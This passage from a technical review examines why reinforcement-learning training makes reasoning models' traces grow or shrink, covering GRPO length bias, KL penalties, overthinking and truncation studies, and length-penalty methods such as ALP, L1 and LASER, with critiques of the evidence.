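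By the same reasoning, responses should shrink when the model sometimes succeeds, and they did. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial average success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. In every set, under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. After PPO training on eight MATH problems with no length penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on the three maths benchmarks and rose from 40.6% to 53.1% on multiple-choice science questions.

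These results fit the theorem, but they also fit the simpler explanation Chen and colleagues gave for their own run, that training removes redundant steps the model copied from its teacher. That could happen regardless of the details of the loss.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Many training recipes penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token.

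If the program adds up the KL penalty over all the tokens, it penalizes longer responses more. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty is 0.1 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 1 for a response of 10,000 tokens, which is as large as the reward for a right answer. If the program averages the penalty over the tokens instead, the penalty is 0.0001 for both responses and no longer depends on length. So two recipes that list the same KL penalty can discourage long responses to quite different degrees.

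Fatemi and colleagues may have seen an extreme case when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on unsolvable olympiad problems, where every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. The model soon produced responses of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur lower penalties. This explanation is incomplete because a model that hasn't changed is identical to its reference and incurs no penalty. Something else must have changed the model first, perhaps noise in the updates, and shorter responses may then have been the easiest way to reduce the penalty.

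The contrast with the PPO run is still informative because, when the model could not solve its problems, one algorithm made its responses longer and the other made them collapse. Neither change can have reflected how much reasoning the problems required. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, so it neither added to nor reduced the growth they report.

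### Clipping whole responses

Algorithms of this family usually make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and they use clipping to stop the model from moving too far. They compare each token's new probability with its probability when the model sampled it. If the ratio of the two is already past a set limit and an update would push it further, they leave that token out of the update.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 successor to GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

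$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The response-level ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It is meant to make training steadier, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. However, clipping now discards either the whole response or none of it.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can make responses shrink. With the limits used in its experiments, a wrong response drops out of the update once training pushes its ratio below 0.998, and a right response drops out once its ratio exceeds 1.0025. The lower limit is closer to 1, so more wrong responses than right ones drop out, and right responses dominate what is left of the update. Differentiating $s_i$ brings the exponent $1/|y_i|$ down as a factor, which restores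 the division by length. Among right responses, that division favours the short ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, and kept everything except the loss function the same. Responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. They compared it with GSPO on two text models as well:

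| Model | Average response, GSPO | Average response, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing a division by length therefore made responses longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments. The two results are compatible because the division reduces the penalty on each token of a long failure and also increases the reward on each token of a short success. Removing it shortens responses when failures supply much of the update, but lengthens them when clipping has removed many of the failures.

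Liu, Yin and colleagues say that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO itself, so the length bias has little effect there. This agrees with the cancellation derived above, but the cancellation holds only while right and wrong responses are about equally long, and the Dr. GRPO comparison found a large difference in the length of wrong responses.

The higher accuracy under LUSPO doesn't prove that longer responses were better. Multiplying the loss by length also gives long responses more influence on the weights and changes the size of the updates, and either effect could have raised accuracy. The reward in these runs also included a penalty for responses that came close to the length cap.

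### Longer traces on questions the model already solves

A question on which every rollout is right adds nothing to the GRPO update, with or without a division by length, so none of the mechanisms so far should affect it. Wu and colleagues tracked a model's responses to questions that it solved in every rollout at the start of training, and found that the responses got longer as training went on. Responses to both training questions and held-out test questions got longer, so the model was not simply overfitting to particular problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model lengthened its responses to easy questions too.

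Wu and colleagues attribute this "length shift" to spillover from harder questions. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, if words such as "wait" and "however" help on hard problems, training makes them more likely everywhere. Each one tends to start a new stretch of reasoning. They found that the number of such words rose with response length on both easy and hard test questions, and rose more on the hard ones.

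Spillover is a plausible explanation, but the word counts are weak evidence for it, because the list of "reasoning words" includes "then", "so", "if" and "therefore", which would appear more often in any longer piece of mathematical writing. A better test would be to train one copy of the model without the hard questions and see whether its responses to the easy ones still got longer.

Another of their experiments gives firmer evidence that the extra text was unnecessary. When every rollout in a group was right, they cut off any response that was more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, so that it could lose its reward. The cuts affected fewer than 0.5% of responses, all on questions the model could already solve, but they also shortened its responses on AIME 2024, a much harder test. The finished model averaged 5,151 tokens there, about a quarter fewer than the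 6,879 averaged by a model trained without the cuts. Accuracy was almost the same, at 52.2% with the cuts and 51.5% without.

Even an unbiased update formula could cause this growth, because easy questions that the model always gets right produce no gradient to counter a habit it learned elsewhere.

### Growth that the task needs

A task needs longer traces when the model is more likely to reach a right answer by continuing to reason than by stopping at the same point. It is hard to tell from response lengths alone whether traces grew for this reason.

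*Re2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem from two models and found that longer responses to the same problem were less often right. It also found that most wrong responses had gone astray early. When the model continued from only the first 20% of a wrong response, its accuracy was usually already well below what it achieved from scratch. The model was often writing more because it had already gone wrong. The correlation between length and accuracy can't show whether continuing was still better than stopping at that point, so it doesn't establish that an unbiased update would shorten traces.

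Changing one part of the training at a time gives clearer evidence of what causes the growth. Liu, Yin and colleagues changed the questions but kept GSPO as the algorithm. Responses shrank when they trained on ViRL39K, a set of science and maths questions with images, and grew when they added DAPO-MATH-17K, whose maths problems require more complex reasoning. The questions clearly matter, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of needing longer reasoning, because harder questions also produce more failures and the division by length penalises long failures less.

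The comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO changes the algorithm but keeps the same questions. Responses grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising, so GRPO's division by response length can't explain all of that growth, which is the most likely to have been necessary for the task. The further growth under GRPO, after the reward's rise had slowed, is much harder to justify as necessary.

Even the growth the two runs share probably overestimates what the task needs, since spillover onto easy questions would appear in both. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's token average and no length penalty, and its responses on AIME 2024 averaged more than 12,000 tokens, with 19.5% accuracy. In the same setup, a run with a length penalty reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens. Nearly half the length in the first run was therefore unnecessary for its accuracy, even though the algorithm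 didn't divide by each response's length. Some of the excess may come from the token average, which lengthened responses in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and some may be spillover.

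## When does a longer trace make the answer worse?

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Xingyu Chen, Jiahao Xu and colleagues, December 2024) gave the name "overthinking" to a pattern in models like OpenAI's o1. The models kept reasoning after a solution had already appeared, particularly on simple problems, according to the summary in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The extra reasoning wastes tokens but doesn't necessarily change the answer. Later studies have examined how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

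*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wasteful overthinking from harmful overthinking. Suppose a program reads a model's current answer after every step of a 40-step trace, and the answer first becomes right after step 12. If the final answer is also right, the last 28 steps were wasteful. If the final answer is wrong, the overthinking was harmful, because the model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

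Wasteful steps are easy to identify only in hindsight. If checking an answer catches a mistake in one trace out of ten, the check looks like waste in the other nine, but the model can't predict which trace needs it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has and rarely changes it. Reflection can still be worth the added length if the changes it makes are usually corrections.

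### Hard questions make traces both long and wrong

Long responses are usually less accurate than short ones, and sometimes much less. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia. On hard problems, 88% of its responses under 2,000 tokens were right, compared with 0.6% of those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens.

A model's long traces can be less accurate than its short ones even when extra length helps, if it writes longer traces on harder questions. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in 90% of its 1,000-token traces and 95% of its 2,000-token traces, and a hard question right in 20% of its 8,000-token traces and 30% of its 12,000-token traces. Longer traces do better on each question, but in the pooled results the long traces are much less accurate. This gap doesn't show that the model would have answered the hard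 question correctly if it had stopped at 2,000 tokens.

One remedy is to compare many traces for the same question, as *Re2* did. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) also held the question fixed and, according to Nohara and colleagues, found that both very short and very long responses were less accurate. Holding the question fixed removes differences in difficulty, but some responses are still long because the reasoning had already gone wrong.

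Truncation avoids this problem too. Researchers cut one finished trace at successive points and make the model answer from the text before each cut. The question and the reasoning up to the earlier of any two cuts stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the text between them.

### What truncation shows

Guan and colleagues truncated traces from six open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 models and three models that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 16 traces from each model for each of 963 questions. They cut each trace at paragraph breaks, about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at each cut.

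For every trace, the analysis starts at the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. It measures how much of the trace comes after that cut and how much accuracy the model has lost by the end. The token counts cover only the trace.

| Benchmark | Share of trace after the best cut | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 (harder competition maths) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
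| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

The models wrote the largest share of unneeded text on MATH, where it lowered their accuracy the least.

Both measures are probably too high, because the best cut scores highest partly by luck. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50% at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest-scoring cut will show about 73% on average, so the trace will seem to lose about 23 points even though the true chance stayed the same. Luck matters less when a model is almost always right, which may partly explain the small loss on MATH.

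Guan and colleagues checked this by recalculating the results with fewer answers per cut. The average loss was 11.1 points with four answers, 9.9 with eight, 9.3 with twelve and 9.0 with sixteen. These values closely follow $7 + 8.2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers per cut, so a rough extrapolation gives a loss of about 7 points with unlimited sampling.

The models averaged 36% accuracy when they had to answer with no trace and 72% with the full one, so reasoning helped them overall. A model's chance of being right rises and falls along a trace. Even a perfectly measured loss between the highest point and the end would not mean that reasoning hurts on average, because the highest point can never be below the end.

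Guan and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy could improve if stopping points were chosen with the results known in advance. The best token limit for each question would raise accuracy from 72% to about 76%, and the best stopping point for each trace would raise it to about 81%. More than half of the possible gain therefore depends on knowing which particular attempt is about to go wrong, which is much harder than knowing how much reasoning a question needs.

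Comparing accuracy at each cut with accuracy at the next gives evidence of harm that doesn't depend on picking the best cut. Early in the traces, accuracy rose more often than it fell. Later, it usually stayed the same, but in some stretches it fell more often than it rose. However, only long traces reach those stretches, and long traces come disproportionately from hard questions.

Caldarella and colleagues report much larger losses. They cut traces at line breaks and took one answer at each cut. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 finished with 58.3% accuracy, but would have scored 91.7% if it had stopped each trace at its first right answer. On GPQA, stopping there would have raised its accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9%. InternS1, another open model, would have gained 33 points on AIME 2025 and 20 on GPQA.

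The gap between a 33-point loss on AIME 2025 and Guan and colleagues' 5-point loss across three years of AIME problems is probably due in large part to how the losses were measured. Caldarella and colleagues count a trace as having reached the right answer if cutting it at any one point produces that answer, even if the model would usually have answered differently from there. Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025 averaged about 370 steps. If a model had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer at each step, it would do so at least once in about 98% of traces of that length. This exaggerates the effect, because answers from neighbouring cuts are not independent, but 91.7% is still best read as an upper limit that no usable stopping rule could reach.

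Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was less common there. In their tests with images and text, it affected 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved free-form ones. This is a reasonable argument that guessing alone doesn't explain the result. But the two groups contain different questions, and if the free-form questions produced longer traces, those traces had more chances to reach the right answer along the way.

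They also tested a rule that can be applied without knowing the right answer, on models that handle images and text. It stops the model once its answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for only two cut it to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. Accuracy fell because some of the removed steps would have corrected answers that were stable but wrong.

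The paper also reports that early stopping made harmful overthinking more common, but its figures are inconsistent. Adding the final accuracy to the rate of harmful overthinking gives the share of traces that reached the right answer at any point. That share is 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% with the five-step rule, but stopping early can't raise it, because a shortened trace can't contain a right answer that the full one lacks.

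### Right answers written down and then lost

When a model is forced to answer, it might give an answer it would not have given yet on its own. Lee and colleagues instead looked for answers the model had already stated in its trace, for example after the words "the answer is". They call it answer drift when one of these answers is right but the final answer is wrong or missing.

In their two detailed examples, both from AIME 2025, the model stated the right answer more than once but kept checking it until it ran out of tokens, so it never gave a final answer. The longer trace clearly did harm in both cases, although the model had not reasoned its way to a different conclusion. Under a token limit, repeated checking that would otherwise only waste tokens can prevent the model from giving an answer.

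Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the habit through training. Their method, DASH, divides a trace at each stated answer and gives each segment its own credit, positive if it ends in a right answer and negative if it ends in a wrong one. They added it to Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 59.5%, while average response length barely changed.

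A gain at constant length suggests that the trace's content mattered more than its length. But the evidence is weak because the average gain is small and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

### Models trained to write more or less

Truncation can't show what happens when training makes a model's traces longer or shorter, because the model may learn to reason differently. Nohara and colleagues studied this by training many copies of three small models on the same questions. Copies of a given model trained for the same number of steps with the same length cap, but the method and strength of length control varied. The trained copies differed widely in average response length.

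On most of the benchmarks, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the copy with no length penalty wrote nearly twice as much as the best copy but was less accurate. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces showed a peak on all four maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the copy with no penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised copy.

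Two things could explain a fall in accuracy at long lengths. The model's most common answer might be wrong on more questions, or the most common answer might still be right while individual attempts miss it more often. To tell these apart, Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 responses per problem and grouped those with the same answer. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is right. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that give some other answer:

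$$\text{mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - p_q^{\text{mode}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of responses to problem $q$ that give its most common answer. An invented example with two questions shows how the measures can move in opposite directions:

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% right | 60% right, the rest scattered |
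| Question 2 | 30% right, 60% agree on one wrong answer | 50% right, the rest scattered |
| Accuracy of a single response | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

The trained models behaved similarly. As responses grew, mode accuracy kept rising even where the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or begun to fall. Leakage rose at long lengths, and in most cases it was also high at very short lengths, where the models' answers had not converged and the most common one was often wrong.

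Someone who takes a single response would therefore do best with a model that writes traces of intermediate length. Someone who can sample many responses and take a vote may still do better with one that writes longer traces, although sampling many responses multiplies the compute, which is already high for a single long trace.

Nohara and colleagues build on a simple mathematical model by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), who studied what happens when a fixed model has to reason for longer. It treats answers as points on a line, spread around a centre with variance $\sigma^2$. The right answer lies at a distance $\Delta$ from that centre, and the reward falls off around it with variance $s^2$. The average reward is then proportional to

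$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2(\sigma^2 + s^2)}\right),$$

which is greatest when $\sigma^2 = \Delta^2 - s^2$. If the centre is far from the right answer, some spread helps because a few attempts will land near it. If the centre is already right, $\Delta$ is zero and any spread lowers the reward. Answers to maths problems don't really lie on a line, but the formula shows why scatter becomes more costly as a model's most common answer improves.

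Scatter may not be the whole explanation. Nohara and colleagues doubled the token limit from 32,000 to 64,000 and found the same peak, so the longest responses weren't failing just because they needed slightly more tokens. But most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second, which suggests that some were stuck and would never have finished. Stuck responses would produce the same gap between the two measures, because they lower single-response accuracy but usually leave the most common answer unchanged.

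There were exceptions on AIME 2025, where both Qwen3 models kept improving with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger one. Nohara and colleagues suggest that this benchmark is so hard that even their longest responses were shorter than the best length. That is possible, but Qwen3-4B-Base peaked at about 6,600 tokens on AIME 2024, which comes from the same contest a year earlier. Each set has only 30 problems, so the position of the peak may depend heavily on which problems are in the test.

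A length penalty also changes which solutions training reinforces, so the copies differ in more than length. The curves are good evidence about which training settings work best, but weaker evidence that a finished model would improve if a user made it write less.

### Tasks on which more reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) directly tested larger reasoning budgets in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. "Inverse scaling" means that performance gets worse as a resource increases, in this case the computation spent on an answer. According to Guan and colleagues, the tests showed such declines on selected tasks and settings. More reasoning can therefore hurt performance, but we can infer little from selected tasks about how often it does so in ordinary use.

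One plausible reason is that every step carries some risk of a mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model must keep track of an exact state through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. They model the chance of an error at move $d$ as

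$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + c\,d,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is about 2% and $c$ is about 0.1 percentage points per move. The chance of completing $m$ moves without a mistake is then at most

$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

For 30 moves this gives about 34%, compared with about 55% if the risk had stayed at 2% throughout. They suggest that the risk grows because the model has more trouble identifying the current state as the text gets longer.

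Guo and colleagues say that extended reasoning causes these failures, but their puzzles that need more moves are also harder, so the accuracy curve doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. In their own test of length, prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by 0.8 points instead of lowering it. The error model is more useful for thinking about unnecessary steps. Every step risks an error, but a step taken after the problem is solved usually doesn't move the solution forward as a required step does.

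It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models of 2026, because the truncation and training experiments described above used open models released in 2025. *Capable yet Parsimonious* concluded that GPT-6 Astra writes out only the crucial steps. That would mean less waste, but a model that writes concisely can still change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Giving up on an approach too soon

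A long trace can also fail because the model spent too little effort on each idea. Yue Wang, Qiuzhi Liu and colleagues (2025) called this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. Guo and colleagues describe it as abandoning a promising line of reasoning before following it through. For example, a model might try ten approaches for 1,000 tokens each, when the third would have worked with another 500. The 10,000-token total would look like overthinking, but cutting the trace short wouldn't help.

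Lee and colleagues counted phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "let me try another way", and found them more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. In one example, a model trained with ordinary GRPO changed approach eight times on a geometry problem and reached its length limit. The model trained with DASH changed approach once, worked through four contradictions, and solved the problem using a little over half as much text. Across the benchmarks, DASH reduced such changes by 41% compared with Dr. GRPO alone.

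The fourfold difference is weaker evidence than it looks because wrong traces are longer, so they have more room for these phrases. When Lee and colleagues counted signals per 100 words among traces of similar length, most of the difference between right and wrong traces came from repeated calculations rather than these phrases. In the shortest group, wrong traces repeated calculations about three times as often as right ones. Each group included different problems, though, so harder problems may have caused both the repetition and the mistakes.

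Changing approach is sometimes right, since *Re2* showed that a bad start can be hard to recover from. To test whether a particular switch was premature, researchers could cut the trace just before it, have the model continue many times with each of the old and new approaches, and compare their accuracy.

Models may also give up on an entire problem. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which models reasoned for longer as puzzles became more complex, up to a point. On the hardest puzzles, the models wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

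## How do length penalties shorten traces, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Judging from outside when a trace should stop is hard, but training can make the model stop sooner by itself, usually through a length penalty on correct responses. Researchers have tried many versions since early 2025, mostly on the models that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces. Those models already write long responses before the penalty is applied, so there is plenty to cut.

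### A penalty on long right answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used the reward

$$R = c\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the whole response. The mean and standard deviation are computed over only the correct rollouts for the same question, so $z$ measures how long a response is relative to those rollouts. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

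Suppose a question has two right rollouts, of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The mean is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, so $z$ is −1 for the short rollout and +1 for the long one. The sigmoid gives about 0.27 and 0.73, and the rewards are

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.27 \approx 0.89 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.4 \times 0.73 \approx 0.71.$$

A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, even an extremely long right answer earns more than a wrong one.

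The penalty depends only on how a response's length compares with those of other correct responses to the same question. A 12,000-token solution to an olympiad problem gets the same penalty as a 600-token solution to a simple sum if each is one standard deviation above the average for its question. This avoids penalizing hard questions for needing longer solutions, but it also means that there is no set length at which the penalty stops. If the model halves the length of all its correct responses, the mean and standard deviation halve too, every $z$ stays the same, and the shorter responses still get a higher reward. The pressure to shorten eases only when short attempts begin to fail or the lengths stop varying.

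Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in an idealised setting. They assume that training can set the probability of every possible response to each question separately, and that every question has at least one correct response. The best model under this reward then always gives the shortest correct response. For most questions that is the bare answer, so the model would write no trace. A real model uses the same weights for every question and often can't find the answer without writing out steps, so it can lose accuracy well before its traces disappear.

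### When every rollout is right

When every rollout in a group is correct, the group has no effect on training under a plain outcome reward, but it does under a length penalty. In the example, the average reward is 0.80, so the short rollout has an advantage of about 0.09 and the long one about −0.09. The whole update for that question comes from the penalty. As a model reliably solves more questions, a larger share of its training only pushes it toward shorter traces.

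GRPO then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, and this makes the pressure much stronger. If $f_i$ stands for $\sigma(z_i)$, the advantage in an all-right group is

$$A_i = \frac{(1-\alpha f_i) - (1-\alpha \bar f)}{\alpha\,\text{std}(f)} = -\frac{f_i - \bar f}{\text{std}(f)},$$

and $\alpha$ has cancelled. The two rollouts get advantages of +1 and −1 however small the penalty is. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 their rewards would be 0.997 and 0.993, a difference that looks negligible, but the update would be the same as with $\alpha$ at 0.4. In groups that also contain wrong answers, the gap between right and wrong makes up most of the standard deviation, so $\alpha$ keeps its effect there.

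Arora and Zanette therefore left the division out. When they put it back in a test with $\alpha$ at only 0.05, responses shrank very quickly and training accuracy fell sharply.

Even without the division, the model can learn to avoid long correct answers. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and lengths are spread evenly around their average, the correct rollouts receive an average reward of about 0.8, and the group mean is about 0.7. A correct response two standard deviations longer than average receives 0.65, so its advantage is about −0.05, and training makes it less likely even though it solved the problem. If the model solved the question only half the time, the same response would have a clearly positive advantage.

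### Savings and losses on maths problems

Arora and Zanette trained two of DeepSeek-AI's fine-tuned models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used 3,200 maths questions, eight rollouts per question and only 100 training steps, which took about 20 hours on four or eight GPUs. These are the results for the larger model, with the trained versions averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Original | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
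|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 133 tokens, 83.6% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

A mild penalty reduced token use on MATH500 by a third and lowered accuracy by about two points. The strongest penalty shortened GSM8K responses by 91% but doubled the share of wrong answers, from 8.0% to 16.4%, a large increase for someone who relies on the model for simple sums.

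The column for $\alpha = 0$ shows that responses shrank even without a penalty. Arora and Zanette traced this to their training code, which divided each response's loss by its length, as the original GRPO does. Removing that division nearly eliminated the 15% drop in average length over the three benchmarks. The penalty's effect is therefore best measured against the $\alpha = 0$ run. On MATH500, a penalty of 0.1 saved 25% of the tokens relative to that run, compared with 37% relative to the model before training.

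The savings were largest on the easiest questions. Arora and Zanette suggest that the original model's correct responses to easy questions vary more in length, so there are more short ones to reinforce. Among eight attempts, the shortest correct response was 44% shorter than average on GSM8K but only 26% shorter on AIME. The reward probably adds to the difference, because a hard question may have only one correct response and so no other to compare its length with.

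The difficulty of the training questions also affects how much traces shorten. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models of the same two sizes on GSM8K with a different penalty and found much larger cuts in the 7-billion-parameter model. It attributes this to GSM8K being too easy for the larger model, which can drop 90% of its reasoning and still get the answer right.

### Stronger penalties on easy questions

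The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) introduced, makes the strength of the penalty depend on how often the model solves the question. Nohara and colleagues write its reward as

$$R = c - \beta\, L \cdot \max\!\left(\text{acc}, \frac{1}{G}\right),$$

where acc is the share of the question's $G$ rollouts that are right and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. Suppose $G$ is 16, $\beta$ is 0.0001 and a response has 2,000 tokens. It loses 0.2 if the model solves the question every time, 0.05 if it solves it a quarter of the time, and 0.0125 if it never does.

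*Just Enough Thinking* concludes that models trained this way learn to judge how hard a problem is and adjust how many tokens they use to match. The reward encourages this, because brevity increases it most on problems the model would have solved anyway. But this form of the penalty also applies to wrong rollouts. When every rollout fails, their rewards differ only by length, so the model learns to produce shorter rollouts even when they are wrong.

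The effect is small unless the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. If it does, $\beta$ and the success rate cancel in any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, so the penalty pushes the model towards shorter traces as strongly on questions it never solves as on questions it always solves. That would defeat the purpose of the method, so developers using ALP have to leave out the division or discard such groups.

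ALP penalizes each token, so it needs the success rate to keep the penalty low on hard questions. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* also applies a small penalty to every token, by discounting a reward that arrives later. If each token reduces the reward by 0.01%, a right answer is worth about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.74 after 3,000, much like the example above. After 12,000 tokens it is worth 0.30, but it would still earn 0.8 under Arora and Zanette's reward if that length were average for its question.

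### Target lengths and tighter caps

The penalties described so far make responses shorter without aiming at any particular length. Arora and Zanette found that asking the model for a particular length didn't work. When they told the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer MATH500 questions in fewer than 256 tokens, it used 4,609 on average. With a limit of 4,096, it used 5,245.

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained models to follow a token count stated in the prompt, with a reward that depends on how well the response complies. In L1-Exact, a response loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target, so with a target of 2,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 loses as much as one of 3,000. L1-Max treats the number as an upper limit.

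Length limits let users control how much compute a model uses, but tight limits reduce accuracy on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter L1 model used about 60% fewer tokens than the original model and averaged 59.0% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, down from 64.2%.

A developer can also lower the length cap during training and count every unfinished response as wrong. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which originally averaged 10,177 tokens per response and 56.9% accuracy over four maths benchmarks. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the average length fell to 2,915 tokens and accuracy to 55.3%. With a cap of 4,096, they fell to 1,646 tokens and 49.4%.

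Accuracy fell most on hard questions. On AIME 2024, it dropped from 28.9% to 24.8% with the looser cap and to 19.2% with the tighter one. Over 75% of the original model's AIME responses were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. A correct solution that needed 9,000 tokens would have earned the same reward as a wrong one.

ThinkPrune, another 2025 method, lowers the cap in three stages so the model has time to adapt to each. When Li, Li and colleagues tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average response fell from 9,775 to 5,250 tokens, while average accuracy stayed at 47.7%. Accuracy still fell by 2 points on AIME 2024 and 3 points on AIME 2025.

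In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute such accuracy losses to poor optimisation rather than to the crude penalty. Their method keeps a plain length cap but scales rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, loosens the clipping limit and changes how it samples training questions. They report responses over 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods. This fits Arora and Zanette's finding that one division in the advantage formula can ruin a training run even when the length penalty is mild.

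Liu, Zhou and colleagues instead changed the reward with a method called LASER, which keeps the cap at 16,384 tokens and adds a lower target length. A correct answer gets a reward of 1.5 if it stays within the target and 1 if it runs over, while a wrong answer gets −0.5. Shortening a response further once it is within the target doesn't increase its reward. With a target of 8,192 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 4,509 tokens and 60.2% accuracy.

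A variant called LASER-D sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and adjusts them during training. It sorts questions by how many of their rollouts are right. For each group, it then picks the shortest target at which it expects at least one complete right response:

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{minimum number of right rollouts} \ge 1$$

Coverage is the share of all responses that fit within the target length. With eight rollouts, an easy question has at least six correct responses, a medium question at least three, and a hard question at least one. The target therefore needs to cover only a sixth of the responses to easy questions and a third of those to medium questions. It has to cover all responses to hard questions, so the bonus gives the model little incentive to shorten its solutions to them.

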